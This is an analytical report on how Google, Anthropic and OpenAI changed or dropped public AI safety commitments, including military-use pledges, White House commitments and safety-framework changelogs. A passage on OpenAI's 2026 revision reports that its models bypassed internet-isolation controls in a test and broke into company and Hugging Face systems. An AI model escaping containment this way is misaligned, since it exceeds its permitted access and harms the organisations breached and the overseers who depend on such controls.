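The agreement most relevant to the old pledge came on 27 April 2026, when Google amended its contract to let the Pentagon use its AI for classified work. Bloomberg Government's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reported that the two sides signed at 4 p.m. The same day, more than 600 employees, including over 20 directors or vice presidents, published a letter asking Pichai to refuse, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026).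 Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) said the Pentagon may use the models for "any lawful government purpose". The Pentagon uses classified networks for sensitive work, including mission planning and weapons targeting.

Under the contract, Google's AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". But *Google pentagon classified ai deal* (TechYes, 2026) also quotes a clause denying Google "any right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". Google must help adjust its safety filters if the government asks. Experts told Nolan that the limits impose no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon (*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, 2026). Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, thought OpenAI's contract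 seemed to offer a guarantee on some domestic surveillance that Google's lacked, but cautioned that OpenAI had published less of its text and that other clauses might undermine the guarantee.

Even taken at face value, the contract's limits are much narrower than the 2018 pledge. The pledge covered weapons in general, but the contract covers only autonomous weapons without human oversight. The pledge also covered surveillance of people anywhere if it violated international norms, while the contract mentions only domestic surveillance.

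Whether the pledge would have ruled out the deal is less clear. Gemini is a general-purpose model whose main purpose is not to injure anyone, and one DeepMind researcher told Nolan that such models are still too large and slow to run on something like a drone. Google could have argued, in 2018 terms, that it was supplying a tool rather than building a weapon. But it had also promised not to deploy AI whose "implementation" was to directly facilitate injury, which could well cover using Gemini to choose targets. With no veto over lawful uses, Google could not have kept that promise, and it might never have learned of a breach on classified networks.

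Turner notes that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently because of an internal ethics review, and calls this good news. The withdrawal suggests that the company still turns down some projects close to weapons, but it now decides case by case, and outsiders have no published rule to check its decisions against.

Google said little to its staff about the classified deal. Turner learned of it late at night from a group chat and says the company never announced it internally. A DeepMind researcher gave Nolan a similar account and added that many colleagues didn't know about the contract and that an internal memo on military partnerships did not explicitly acknowledge it. Google said more publicly. A spokesperson confirmed the amendment to Bloomberg, and in a statement carried by the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*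 (2026), Google said it was proud to support national security. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reported that on 1 May the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements for classified networks.

Hassabis's remark to Time seems to be the closest Google has come to discussing what happened to the 2018 pledge. According to PC Gamer's *The AI era is no longer a distant promise*, Google called its AI Principles "north star standards" in its annual responsibility report in early 2026. By then, the principles no longer excluded anything by name.

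A separate public pledge from 2018, organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, is harder for Google to rewrite. DeepMind, Hassabis and Jeff Dean, later Google's chief scientist, signed it, promising not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner argues that signatories who stayed after the April deal should explain how the deal fits the pledge, say that they no longer hold to it, or resign. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that several employees resigned over the deal. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, left in October over the company's military contracts. Dean left in August, though Turner found no public evidence that the deal was the reason.

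## Anthropic's removal of its White House commitments from its website, March 2025

In early March 2025, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, reported that Anthropic had deleted from its website the commitments it made to the Biden White House in July 2023. Anthropic said it still meant to keep the commitments, whereas OpenAI and Google had given up the promises they deleted. Later versions of Anthropic's page list them again.

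### What disappeared

Anthropic had gathered its promises in one place only a few months earlier. *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue* (Swift, 2024) reports that the new hub set out 72 promises from the previous 16 months, back to July 2023. Anthropic's policy chief called the hub an effort to "walk the walk when you talk the talk".

On 27 February 2025 Anthropic launched a broader Transparency Hub, according to Plushcap's *Company Data Deep Dive*, which tracks company blogs. By 6 March the Midas Project, which monitors companies' web pages for changes, had posted on X that the 2023 commitments were gone. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported that the deleted text included promises to share information about managing AI risks and to research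 bias and discrimination. A separate pledge on AI-generated sexual images remained on the website.

The two promises in that report match the second and seventh of the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In the second, companies agree to set up or join a forum for developing shared safety standards that can also share information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to bypass safeguards. In the seventh, they agree to prioritize research on risks to society, including harmful bias, and commit "generally" to protecting privacy and children and to empowering their trust and safety teams. Anthropic seems to have removed the whole 2023 list, since its page lists the eight commitments as a single entry.

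### Anthropic's response

Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied in the Midas Project's thread, "This isn't a change in substance". He added that it had "caused some confusion" and that Anthropic was "working on a fix", and ended with "We continue to follow the White House Voluntary Commitments."

People of Color in Tech took this to mean that the removal was unintentional, but the quoted words would be just as true if someone had cut the list on purpose, believing that the promise would stand without it. Clark didn't explain the removal and replied only after an outsider had noticed it. But Clark did state plainly whether the promise still held, which Google's spokesperson had not done a month earlier.

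If Clark was right, this was not a silent edit in the strict sense, because Anthropic had withdrawn nothing. A company withdraws a promise when it no longer accepts that others may hold it to its word. Deleting the text may be a way of doing that, or it may be careless website maintenance. The difference between withdrawing a promise and deleting its text is especially clear when the promise was made to a government, because the company's web page is only a copy. The White House text doesn't tie the commitments to one president, and Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the commitments survived the repeal of Biden's executive order on AI.

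### What Anthropic put back

Anthropic had restored the pledge by 28 August 2025. The version of its web page from that date lists eight sets of voluntary commitments, with the 2023 White House commitments fourth. It has no note that the entry had been missing.

An older copy in Anthropic's archive has the same eight entries, so the company may have made the repair much sooner, but the date on the copy is unreliable. Anthropic stamped it "Last updated Nov 19, 2024", yet it uses the name Transparency Hub and describes the Anthropic Economic Index, a study of how people use Claude at work, which the company launched in February 2025. Anthropic must therefore have edited the page without updating the stamp. The copy could date from the few days between the hub's launch and the deletion, or from after the repair. A capture dated by an outsider would show which.

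The restored entry also gives less detail than it could. Each section of the page describes part of Anthropic's work and ends with a "Related Commitments" line listing the promises that the work helps to meet. None of these lines in the archived copy or the August version includes the 2023 White House commitments. For example, the section on sharing information about risks lists a G7 international code of conduct and two sets of commitments from Seoul, although the White House commitments cover the same subject. Readers can see that Anthropic accepts the White House commitments, but they have to work out for themselves how the company thinks it is meeting them.

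Anthropic's current version, dated 23 July 2026, still doesn't name the 2023 commitments in those lines, though it has added newer ones such as the Trusted Tech Alliance. That doesn't show that Anthropic has dropped the pledge, because the August 2025 version left it out of the same lines while including it in the list. The descriptions of the work itself have changed somewhat:

| Subject of the 2023 pledge | Archived copy from early 2025 | Version of July 2026 |
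|---|---|---|
| Sharing information on risks | Membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group; "an initiative to fund third-party evaluations" | Same membership, plus the Forum's plans to share with non-members; Anthropic "may fund" such evaluations |
| Research on bias | Research on "discriminatory model outputs" | Same, alongside research on political evenhandedness |
| Protection against insiders | "Insider Threat Safeguards" in a section heading | Heading mentions only cybersecurity |
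| Marking AI-generated content | Anthropic follows technical developments | Anthropic is preparing to comply with applicable laws |

Anthropic's current page still covers both subjects at the centre of the Midas Project's complaint. "May fund" is weaker than the old wording, but the page still describes an initiative to pay for outside evaluations. Removing the words about insiders makes the pledge only slightly harder to check. Wang and colleagues found that Anthropic was the only one of 16 companies whose documents indicated that it had an insider-risk programme, although the archived copy gave no details of one under that heading. Laws on marking AI-generated content have begun to replace the voluntary promise, much as the White House text anticipated.

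### Three explanations

If Anthropic removed the list because it wanted to abandon the commitments, it would be expected to keep the list off its website, stop describing the work and eventually do less of it. The first two predictions were wrong, since later pages include the list and describe the work. The third is harder to check, but Wang and colleagues provide a baseline from shortly before the deletion. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company on documents it had published by the end of 2024. Anthropic scored 80%, second only to OpenAI's 83%. Only those two companies got credit for sharing information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

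Repeating that exercise on newer documents would probably reveal a large retreat from information sharing. It would be less useful for assessing the seventh commitment, on bias research, which is so broad that Wang and colleagues had trouble deciding what would satisfy it. Anthropic later loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy, but that policy is separate from the White House commitments.

The restored list is weaker evidence in Anthropic's favor than it looks, since a company caught trying to drop a promise might also put the text back. Clark's reply is better evidence because it publicly reaffirmed the whole list, which would make dropping it later more embarrassing. Someone who wanted out of the commitments could have said that the world had changed, as Google had just done.

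Anthropic may have wanted to avoid association with the previous administration, and so removed the Biden White House's name while continuing the work under other labels. The timing fits this explanation. Donald Trump had revoked Biden's executive order and told federal agencies to promote AI "free from ideological bias" in an order that did not mention discrimination, as People of Color in Tech noted. This made it awkward to display a Biden-era list that included research on discrimination. The section lines also fit, since they credit the G7 and Seoul for work that the White House list also covers.

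But the pledge on sexual images also came from Biden's White House, in 2024, and Anthropic kept it and named it in the relevant section. It may have survived because few people in either party would object to it. The explanation also implies that Anthropic would have kept the 2023 list off its page while Trump was in office, but the August 2025 version included the list, along with a mention of the Trump White House's Pledge to America's Youth, an education initiative that Anthropic had joined.

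Anthropic's later dealings with the administration offer little evidence about why it removed the commitments in March 2025, because a company's approach to a government can change within a year. In October 2025, after a White House official criticised Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, stressed that the company agreed with the administration on "key areas of AI policy", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pushes Back After Criticism From White House Official* (2025). Anthropic later went to court to fight the government's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes.

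Anthropic may have removed the commitments while reorganizing a web page. If so, we would expect the deletion to come close to a redesign, a correction to follow once somebody complained, and little change in how Anthropic described its work. All of that happened. According to Plushcap's summary of the launch post, the new hub was meant to bring several transparency initiatives and voluntary commitments into a single framework. Anthropic says in the introduction to the commitments page that its commitments overlap considerably. Someone merging the material could have lost the 2023 list by accident, or cut it as a duplicate of later promises.

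A clumsy edit that dropped one of the eight entries at random would have had a one-in-eight chance of removing the 2023 White House list, the one with the most obvious political reason for removal. The removal of this list in particular therefore favours the political explanation. It is weaker evidence if an editor was looking for duplicates, because the 2023 list was among the oldest and the Seoul commitments had restated it.

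A capture of the page from before 27 February 2025 would help distinguish between these accounts. If the old sections named the 2023 commitments and the new ones didn't, someone removed the name from several places, which is hard to do by accident. If the old sections never named them, the deletion may have involved a single entry.

Based on current evidence, the removal was most likely part of a reorganization, and the least likely explanation is that Anthropic had abandoned the commitments. Politics may also have influenced the decision, since whoever was rewriting the page may have found this list the easiest to cut.

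### Why the text matters if the promise stands

The deletion arguably did little harm. Nobody could have enforced the commitments in court, the government's text was still online, and Clark, a co-founder, quickly restated the promise in a reply on X. But the government's copy, now in an archive of the Biden White House's website, shows only what the companies accepted in 2023. To know whether Anthropic still accepts the commitments, outsiders need a statement from Anthropic, preferably in a place where they would think to look. Clark's reply was such a statement, but X is a less obvious place to look for it than the company's website.

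Outsiders also need an account of what the company is doing to keep its promise. The White House set up no system for monitoring the commitments, so Wang and colleagues took their scoring criteria from the government's text and all their evidence from the companies' own publications. They note that companies often remove old documents from their websites, which made the evidence harder to find. Under their method, a company that keeps sharing information about risks but deletes every description of that work gets the same score as one that has stopped sharing. Anyone else trying to check the promise from outside has the same problem.

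Anthropic relies on the page too. In April 2025, a few weeks after the dispute, it filed its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), which describes how it manages risks. When asked how it defines and classifies those risks, the company referred readers to the voluntary commitments section of its Transparency Hub, so any edit to that section also changes the answer that readers of the G7 report will find.

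A deletion can also make it unclear when a promise ended. Suppose Anthropic had left the list off its page and shared less information a year later. Critics would have called that a broken commitment, and the company could have replied that it had stopped listing the commitment long before. Clark's statement that Anthropic still accepted the commitments after deleting the list makes that defence much harder to use. The Midas Project got that statement by noticing the deletion and asking about it publicly.

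## OpenAI's list of safety framework changes that left one out, April 2025

On 15 April 2025, OpenAI published a new version of its safety framework that ended with a list of twelve changes. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out that the list did not mention that OpenAI had cut back its promise to test fine-tuned models (models trained further for a particular purpose). Readers had little reason to suspect an omission, because OpenAI had told them far more about this revision than about the change to its military ban in January 2024, and some of the changes it listed were unflattering.

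### What OpenAI promised about fine-tuned models

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, labelled a beta, in December 2023 (OpenAI, 2023). The company said it would track four kinds of dangerous ability: cyberattacks, persuasion, models acting on their own, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It would rate each model from low to critical on all four, and it would not release one that still scored above medium with its safeguards in place.

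These ratings depend on tests, which can understate a model's capabilities. A model that gives vague answers about growing a pathogen might give much better ones after further training on laboratory protocols. Further training can also make a model stop refusing dangerous requests. A developer can do this training itself and test the result to find out the worst case.

In 2023, under the heading "Evaluating pre-mitigation risk", OpenAI promised to run its tests on base models and "also on fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector", with no safeguards in place.

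OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) made the promise of fine-tuned tests conditional. The company wrote on page 8 that its tests should approximate the most an attacker could get out of a model, and that testers should tailor them to the access they expect attackers to have. Its one example was "doing finetuning if the weights will be released", which makes sense because anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it. But OpenAI doesn't release the weights of its leading models, and the new wording doesn't commit it to fine-tuned tests of those models.

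According to a footnote on page 9, models that OpenAI fine-tunes from one it has already rated below its "High" threshold "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless the company has reason to believe that their abilities have increased significantly. This is slightly circular, because testing is the obvious way to find out whether they have, although forecasts or user reports might also suggest an increase.

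### Adler's complaint

Adler wrote on X that "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments." Fortune (2025) summarised the objection as a complaint that the framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. That summary is a little too broad, because the example on page 8 still covers models whose weights OpenAI plans to release, and page 9 lists "enabling finetuning" among the changes that can bring an existing model back under the framework. But Adler was right that OpenAI had weakened the promise.

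Adler also said he was "overall happy to see the Preparedness Framework updated", and that the work "wasn't strictly required". According to Fortune, other commentators praised the updated framework's clearer risk categories and its greater attention to models that might copy themselves or evade safeguards.

OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly to Adler's point, though it could have defended the new rule on its merits. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI still tests a variant of each model that almost never refuses, using the best tools available. This should reveal abilities that refusals would otherwise hide, but not skills that a model would gain only from more training. Those skills matter less if outsiders can't retrain the model, but would matter a great deal if somebody stole the weights, which both versions treat as a serious danger.

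### Checking the changelog

None of the twelve entries in the changelog, on pages 14 and 15, mentions fine-tuning. The closest is the sixth, in which OpenAI says it has provided "more detail on our capability elicitation approach" (elicitation means getting a model to show its full abilities) and will consider a range of techniques. A reader who wondered about fine-tuning would probably stop there and conclude that OpenAI had only explained its testing more fully.

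Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI commentator who publishes as thezvi, told readers of *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* not to rely on the list because "It is incomplete." Comparing the two versions bears this out, since at least three other weakened promises are missing:

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 | In the changelog? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | One of four tracked risks | Handled outside the framework | Yes |
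| Safety drills | Recommended at least once a year | No schedule | Yes |
| A rival releasing a dangerous system | No provision | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards | Yes, in vague terms |
| Tests of fine-tuned versions | Part of the evaluations | Depend on expected access | No |
| Repeat tests during training | Include any more-than-doubling of effective compute | At a chosen checkpoint, if forecasts justify it | No |
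| Outside checks on the tests | Independent third parties "will" audit them | Independent tests if OpenAI thinks a release warrants them and they are feasible | No |
| Changing the framework | Teams submit evidence for and against | An internal safety group reviews the proposal | No |

Effective compute measures computing power, including improvements in algorithms. The old promise of outside audits was weaker than it looks because OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decided how often they would happen. Still, "will be audited" is firmer than an offer to arrange independent tests when OpenAI thinks they are needed.

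The last row is directly relevant to Adler's complaint. Under the 2023 rules, a team that wanted to change the framework had to write up the evidence for and against the change. If OpenAI followed those rules, someone there wrote a case for relaxing the fine-tuning promise, and the company could have summarised it in a sentence.

The 2023 version also gave a dedicated Preparedness team the job of running the tests and sending monthly reports to the company's leaders and board. The 2025 version doesn't mention that team, and the changelog covers the new division of labour in an entry that begins "Clarify the governance process". *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026, which the company disputes. The framework in force by then no longer committed OpenAI to having the team.

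### The changes OpenAI did disclose

OpenAI was much more open about persuasion. In the fourth changelog entry, it says it will handle persuasion risks outside the framework, through its rules for how models behave, its ban on using its tools for political campaigning, and its investigations of misuse. It explains on page 8 that this is because persuasion doesn't fit its criteria for severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

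OpenAI announced this reversal, though its explanation is open to challenge. In 2023 the company had called the most extreme level of persuasion "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states", which sounds severe enough to track. Because OpenAI announced the change, critics could make that argument immediately. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 companion document on legal duties, covers a similar subject, with risk tiers for "harmful manipulation".

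The company also disclosed that it would "Deprioritize safety drills", and said it preferred to test its safeguards by attacking them continuously. Such a blunt heading suggests that it wasn't trying to hide every commitment it weakened.

The provision about rivals is a less clear-cut example of openness. On page 12, OpenAI says it may adjust the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a system with High or Critical abilities and without comparable protection. It sets three conditions:

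- the adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- OpenAI must publicly acknowledge that it is making the adjustment
- its safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's, and it must share information to support that claim

Page 12 clearly allows OpenAI to lower its standards, but the changelog describes this as clarifying the company's focus on "marginal risk" and outlining its approach to "maintaining responsible safeguards". Someone who read only the changelog could easily think OpenAI had tightened its standards. The second condition is unusual because it commits OpenAI in advance to announcing when it lowers them, but it applies only to adjustments made because of a rival. It would not have required the company to announce the change to fine-tuning tests.

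### How a partial list misleads

Without a changelog, careful readers know they have to compare the two versions to find the changes. A list of twelve changes seems to make that comparison unnecessary. If the list includes several admissions that a publicist would have preferred to leave out, readers will also tend to assume that OpenAI has been frank about everything else. The disclosed changes therefore make readers less likely to suspect that others are missing.

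OpenAI rewrote the framework so heavily that readers depended even more on the list. It reorganised the document, replaced much of the terminology and dropped the lower two risk levels. A diff would mark nearly everything as changed, as would a redline, the format Anthropic has used for its own safety policy, so neither makes it easy to spot one weakened promise. Someone has to read both versions and match up the promises by subject.

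OpenAI only partly acknowledged the fine-tuning change, since it never named this pledge. Its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), said the revision brought a sharper focus, "stronger requirements" and clearer guidance. Some of that description is fair, although *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for the new safeguards against misuse.

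There is a good innocent explanation for the omission. OpenAI introduced its list with "Key changes include", so it did not present the list as complete. The new rule on fine-tuning appears in parentheses in a passage about testing methods. Whoever compiled the list may have considered it a technical detail or thought the sixth entry covered it.

This explains how the omission could have happened without any intent to hide it, but the list was still inadequate. A changelog for safety promises should warn readers about any promise they can no longer rely on, even if the company thinks the change is minor. OpenAI did say that it had retired the terms "low" and "medium" because they played no operational role, but a line about fine-tuning would have been more useful to anyone trying to hold the company to its promises.

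### The rewrite OpenAI announced in August 2026

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into part of the company's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A research model that OpenAI had no plans to release was mainly responsible, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

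On 18 August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) it would "evolve our Preparedness Framework" to bring together safeguards for training and deployment. It cited the breach and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* called this a rewrite of a document that mostly dated from 2023. OpenAI stressed to reporters that its new safety measures were not simply a reaction to the breach.

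OpenAI began this revision more openly, writing that it was important to be "transparent about how our approach is changing", and it described some old practices alongside the new ones. For example, it admitted that its monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. It also disclosed a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models and said its largest planned run of that kind remained on hold.

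But almost every change in the post tightens the framework, and a company has little reason to hide such changes. OpenAI gave advance notice that the framework would change but didn't say whether it would drop any existing promises. How candid it is about the rewrite will depend on what it says about any promises it loosens.

On page 12 of the 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached Critical, though it did not promise to. On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, it announced that Astra met that threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. It made that judgment under the existing framework, before the expected update. OpenAI said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened protections, which it described in blog posts before including them in a new framework.

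On 28 September, in another post, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any of their most advanced reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. It offered initial guidelines and said it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices".

On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which sets out different safeguards for research, use by staff and public release. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI has strengthened its requirements for training, testing and release since the breach, and that any employee can propose an incident for public disclosure. The disclosure policy covers failures of safeguards, not changes to published promises. The document has sections on the three stages and on responding to incidents, but none listing changes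 to the Preparedness Framework.

Readers who start from OpenAI's safety page may not realise that the April 2025 framework still matters. ConductAtlas (2026) compared captures of the page from 2 June and 19 August and found that OpenAI had replaced the framework's announcement among its featured resources with newer material, including the August post. As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published a third version of the framework, so there is no new changelog. The latest version still contains the conditional wording on fine-tuned models.

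## Anthropic's safety policy: an unhighlighted change and an announced reversal, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, before any other AI company had a safety framework of this kind. The policy was built around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Models with more dangerous abilities were assigned higher levels, which required Anthropic to have stricter protections in place. ASL-2 covered the models of 2023, which showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but were too unreliable to be much use to an attacker. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic left the definition of ASL-4 for later.

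The company has since dropped two promises from this policy. In March 2025 it recorded that it had dropped its promise to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, but only on the last page of a PDF. In February 2026 it withdrew its promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind, and published a long post explaining why.

### Staying one level ahead

In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) accepted that it could not sensibly write rules for models several generations away, so it promised to write them one level ahead and to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". The lead time mattered because a company that writes the rules for a dangerous model after building it will be tempted to write rules the model already meets.

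The wording of the promise varies across the document. In the introduction, Anthropic commits to defining ASL-4. In its list of commitments, it promises only to define "ASL-4 evaluations" (tests that would show a model was approaching ASL-4) before it first trains an ASL-3 model. A summary table mentions both the capabilities and the tests. It is therefore unclear whether Anthropic also had to work out the safeguards that ASL-4 models would need. The introduction suggests that it had to, since Anthropic said it was defining ASL-2 and ASL-3 in that document and listed safeguards for both.

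Anthropic rewrote the policy in October 2024. "ASL" now meant a set of safeguards rather than a kind of model, and a "capability threshold" was the level of ability at which a model needed the next set. In version 2.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic wrote that it was still working on the thresholds for ASL-4, would add them to the policy, and would test any ASL-3 model against them before deploying it, which moved the deadline from before training to before release.

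The changelog for that version has eleven entries. In them, Anthropic disclosed several changes, including that it had removed a commitment to protect ASL-2 models against certain attacks and was giving up tests fixed in advance. On its website, it admitted to several small breaches of the first version, such as finishing a round of tests three days late. But none of the changelog entries mentions the ASL-4 deadline. Anthropic introduced the list as the most notable changes, although its own update clause called for a record of any differences.

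A more important change is also missing from the list. In 2023 Anthropic had written that other companies' dangerous models would not justify dangerous models of its own. It allowed for loosening its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe, and in consultation with governments. A footnote in version 2.0 added a much broader exception. Anthropic might lower its requirements if another leading developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world. The reasoning was that Anthropic would then be adding little to the danger. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

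In its announcement, quoted the same day in Stein-Perlman's *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024), Anthropic said it was "maintaining our commitment" not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. This was true only in a weaker sense, since the company could now decide that lesser safeguards were adequate if a rival was careless.

### The sentence in the changelog

Anthropic explicitly ended the ASL-4 promise in version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect on 31 March 2025. In the changelog, the company wrote that it had "decided not to maintain a commitment to define ASL-N+1 evaluations" by the time it developed ASL-N models. "ASL-N+1" means the level above the one a model has reached. Anthropic said that dangerous abilities do not naturally arrive in neat levels, so tying them together would add needless complexity. It said it would reconsider all its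 thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

The replacement was weaker in that Anthropic no longer had to describe safeguards a level ahead, though it still promised to describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it.

Anthropic's website has a separate version history with a short summary of each update. The March 2025 summary calls the changes "minor updates" and follows the changelog closely in describing the new thresholds and the new commitment to reconsider the list. It leaves out the changelog's next sentence, the only one that told readers Anthropic had abandoned a promise. Whoever shortened the text may simply have thought that sentence too technical for a web page.

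### Claude Opus 4 and Anthropic's replies

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under ASL-3. The company had not established that the model needed those protections but could not rule this out. The same day, the journalist Garrison Lovely reported that Anthropic had reached ASL-3 without publicly defining ASL-4, and that it had removed its promise to do so without flagging the change in its version history.

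An Anthropic spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. The spokesperson rejected the suggestion that Anthropic could change the policy at any time, saying the board had to approve changes in consultation with the company's outside trust. After the article came out, Anthropic added that the current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely included this reply and a correction noting that a redline linked from the version history discussed the change.

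Anthropic could have given a better answer by pointing to the changelog of version 2.1, where it had plainly stated the withdrawal and the reason for it. A copy of the file from 2 April 2025 shows that Anthropic wrote this well before anyone complained.

Anthropic was about half right on the substance. By May 2025 its policy included a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme, and the company expected this threshold to require ASL-4 protections. An online reply, apparently from an employee, said Anthropic had tested Opus 4 against its higher thresholds before release, which led at least one critic to withdraw an accusation. But Anthropic had not published the warning-sign tests it promised in 2023, and it had put off describing the ASL-4 safeguards to "a future update".

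Anthropic never completed that definition. In February 2026, nine months after it activated ASL-3, Anthropic (2026) described its higher levels as "largely undefined". It said it had "hoped" to develop them in more detail once it better understood more capable models, though in 2023 it had called this a commitment.

### Insiders and the security standard

Eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic had also narrowed the security standard that the model would have to meet. The ASL-3 standard requires strong protection against most people who might try to steal a model's weights. Until 14 May 2025 that included Anthropic's own employees, with one exception for highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. Version 2.2 widened the exception:

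```
  Outside the scope of ASL-3 security:
- highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders
+ sophisticated insiders
+ state-compromised insiders
```

Anthropic described the old and new exceptions and explained the difference in the changelog to version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. For biological and similar weapons, the company was concerned that many people would get access to an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a trick that defeats a model's safeguards, than through theft, and added that few employees could steal a model anyway. For AI that automates AI research, it was mostly concerned that the system would sabotage the company from inside, which does not depend on anyone stealing it.

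The argument about weapons is open to question, because a single thief could pass the weights to any number of people. But Anthropic made the argument in public, where critics could answer it. The version history also gave the same before-and-after description, though it called the change "a minor revision". The change was therefore an announced reversal under the three-part test.

Neither notice mentions that the standard was about to apply to a released model for the first time. If Anthropic could not have met the older standard by 22 May, it would have had to delay the release or break its own policy without the edit. Nothing it has published shows whether it could have met that standard in time.

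### Does a redline count as an acknowledgment?

A redline at least shows readers the deleted words, which OpenAI and Google did not do when they dropped their military and weapons pledges. It is still a poor way to tell people that a promise has ended, because they have to suspect a change, open the right file, and recognise the deletion that matters among many that don't. A change recorded only in a redline is a partial acknowledgment, since the company discloses the edit but usually doesn't explain it.

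The ASL-4 change was better documented than that. Taken alone, the March 2025 changelog entry meets the requirements for an announced reversal, and a company determined to hide the change probably wouldn't have written it. But the entry came five months after Anthropic first loosened the deadline, a change it did not list at the time. The entry was also hard to recognise, because readers who remembered a promise to "define ASL-4" had to work out that "ASL-N+1 evaluations" referred to the same thing. Anthropic disclosed the change where its closest readers would find it, but left it out of the summary that everyone else was likely to see. Prominence is not one of the three parts of an acknowledgment, but it mattered more here than the wording did, and one more sentence on the web page would have fixed the problem.

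### The end of the pause commitment

The central commitment in Anthropic's original 2023 policy, set in bold type, was to pause training or delay new models whenever the company's ability to build them outran its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. Anthropic also said it would manage its finances so that it could afford to stop. It called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement prepared for the British government.

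Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change in its opening pages as a response to a collective action problem. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused to build better safeguards while the rest carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

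The accompanying post gives three further reasons:

- Tests had not settled whether models were dangerous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. Slower laboratory studies were out of date by the time they finished.
- Governments had moved slowly, and US policy had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
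- A single company might be unable to meet the requirements at higher levels. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

Anthropic said it could have dealt with this by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but that doing so would have undermined the policy's intent.

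The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do:

| Subject | Versions 2.0 to 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready for a dangerous model | Restrict deployment and pause further training | No general duty to pause; Anthropic explains whether the benefits justify the risks |
| Less careful rivals | Anthropic may lower its requirements, under a footnote | Anthropic starts from lower requirements and raises them in some circumstances |
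| Protecting weights from state attackers | Required at the highest threshold for AI research | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Future safety work | Broad standards for higher levels, mostly undefined | A published roadmap of specific goals, which are not "hard commitments" |
| Overall assessment of risk | Separate reports on capabilities and safeguards | A public Risk Report every three to six months |

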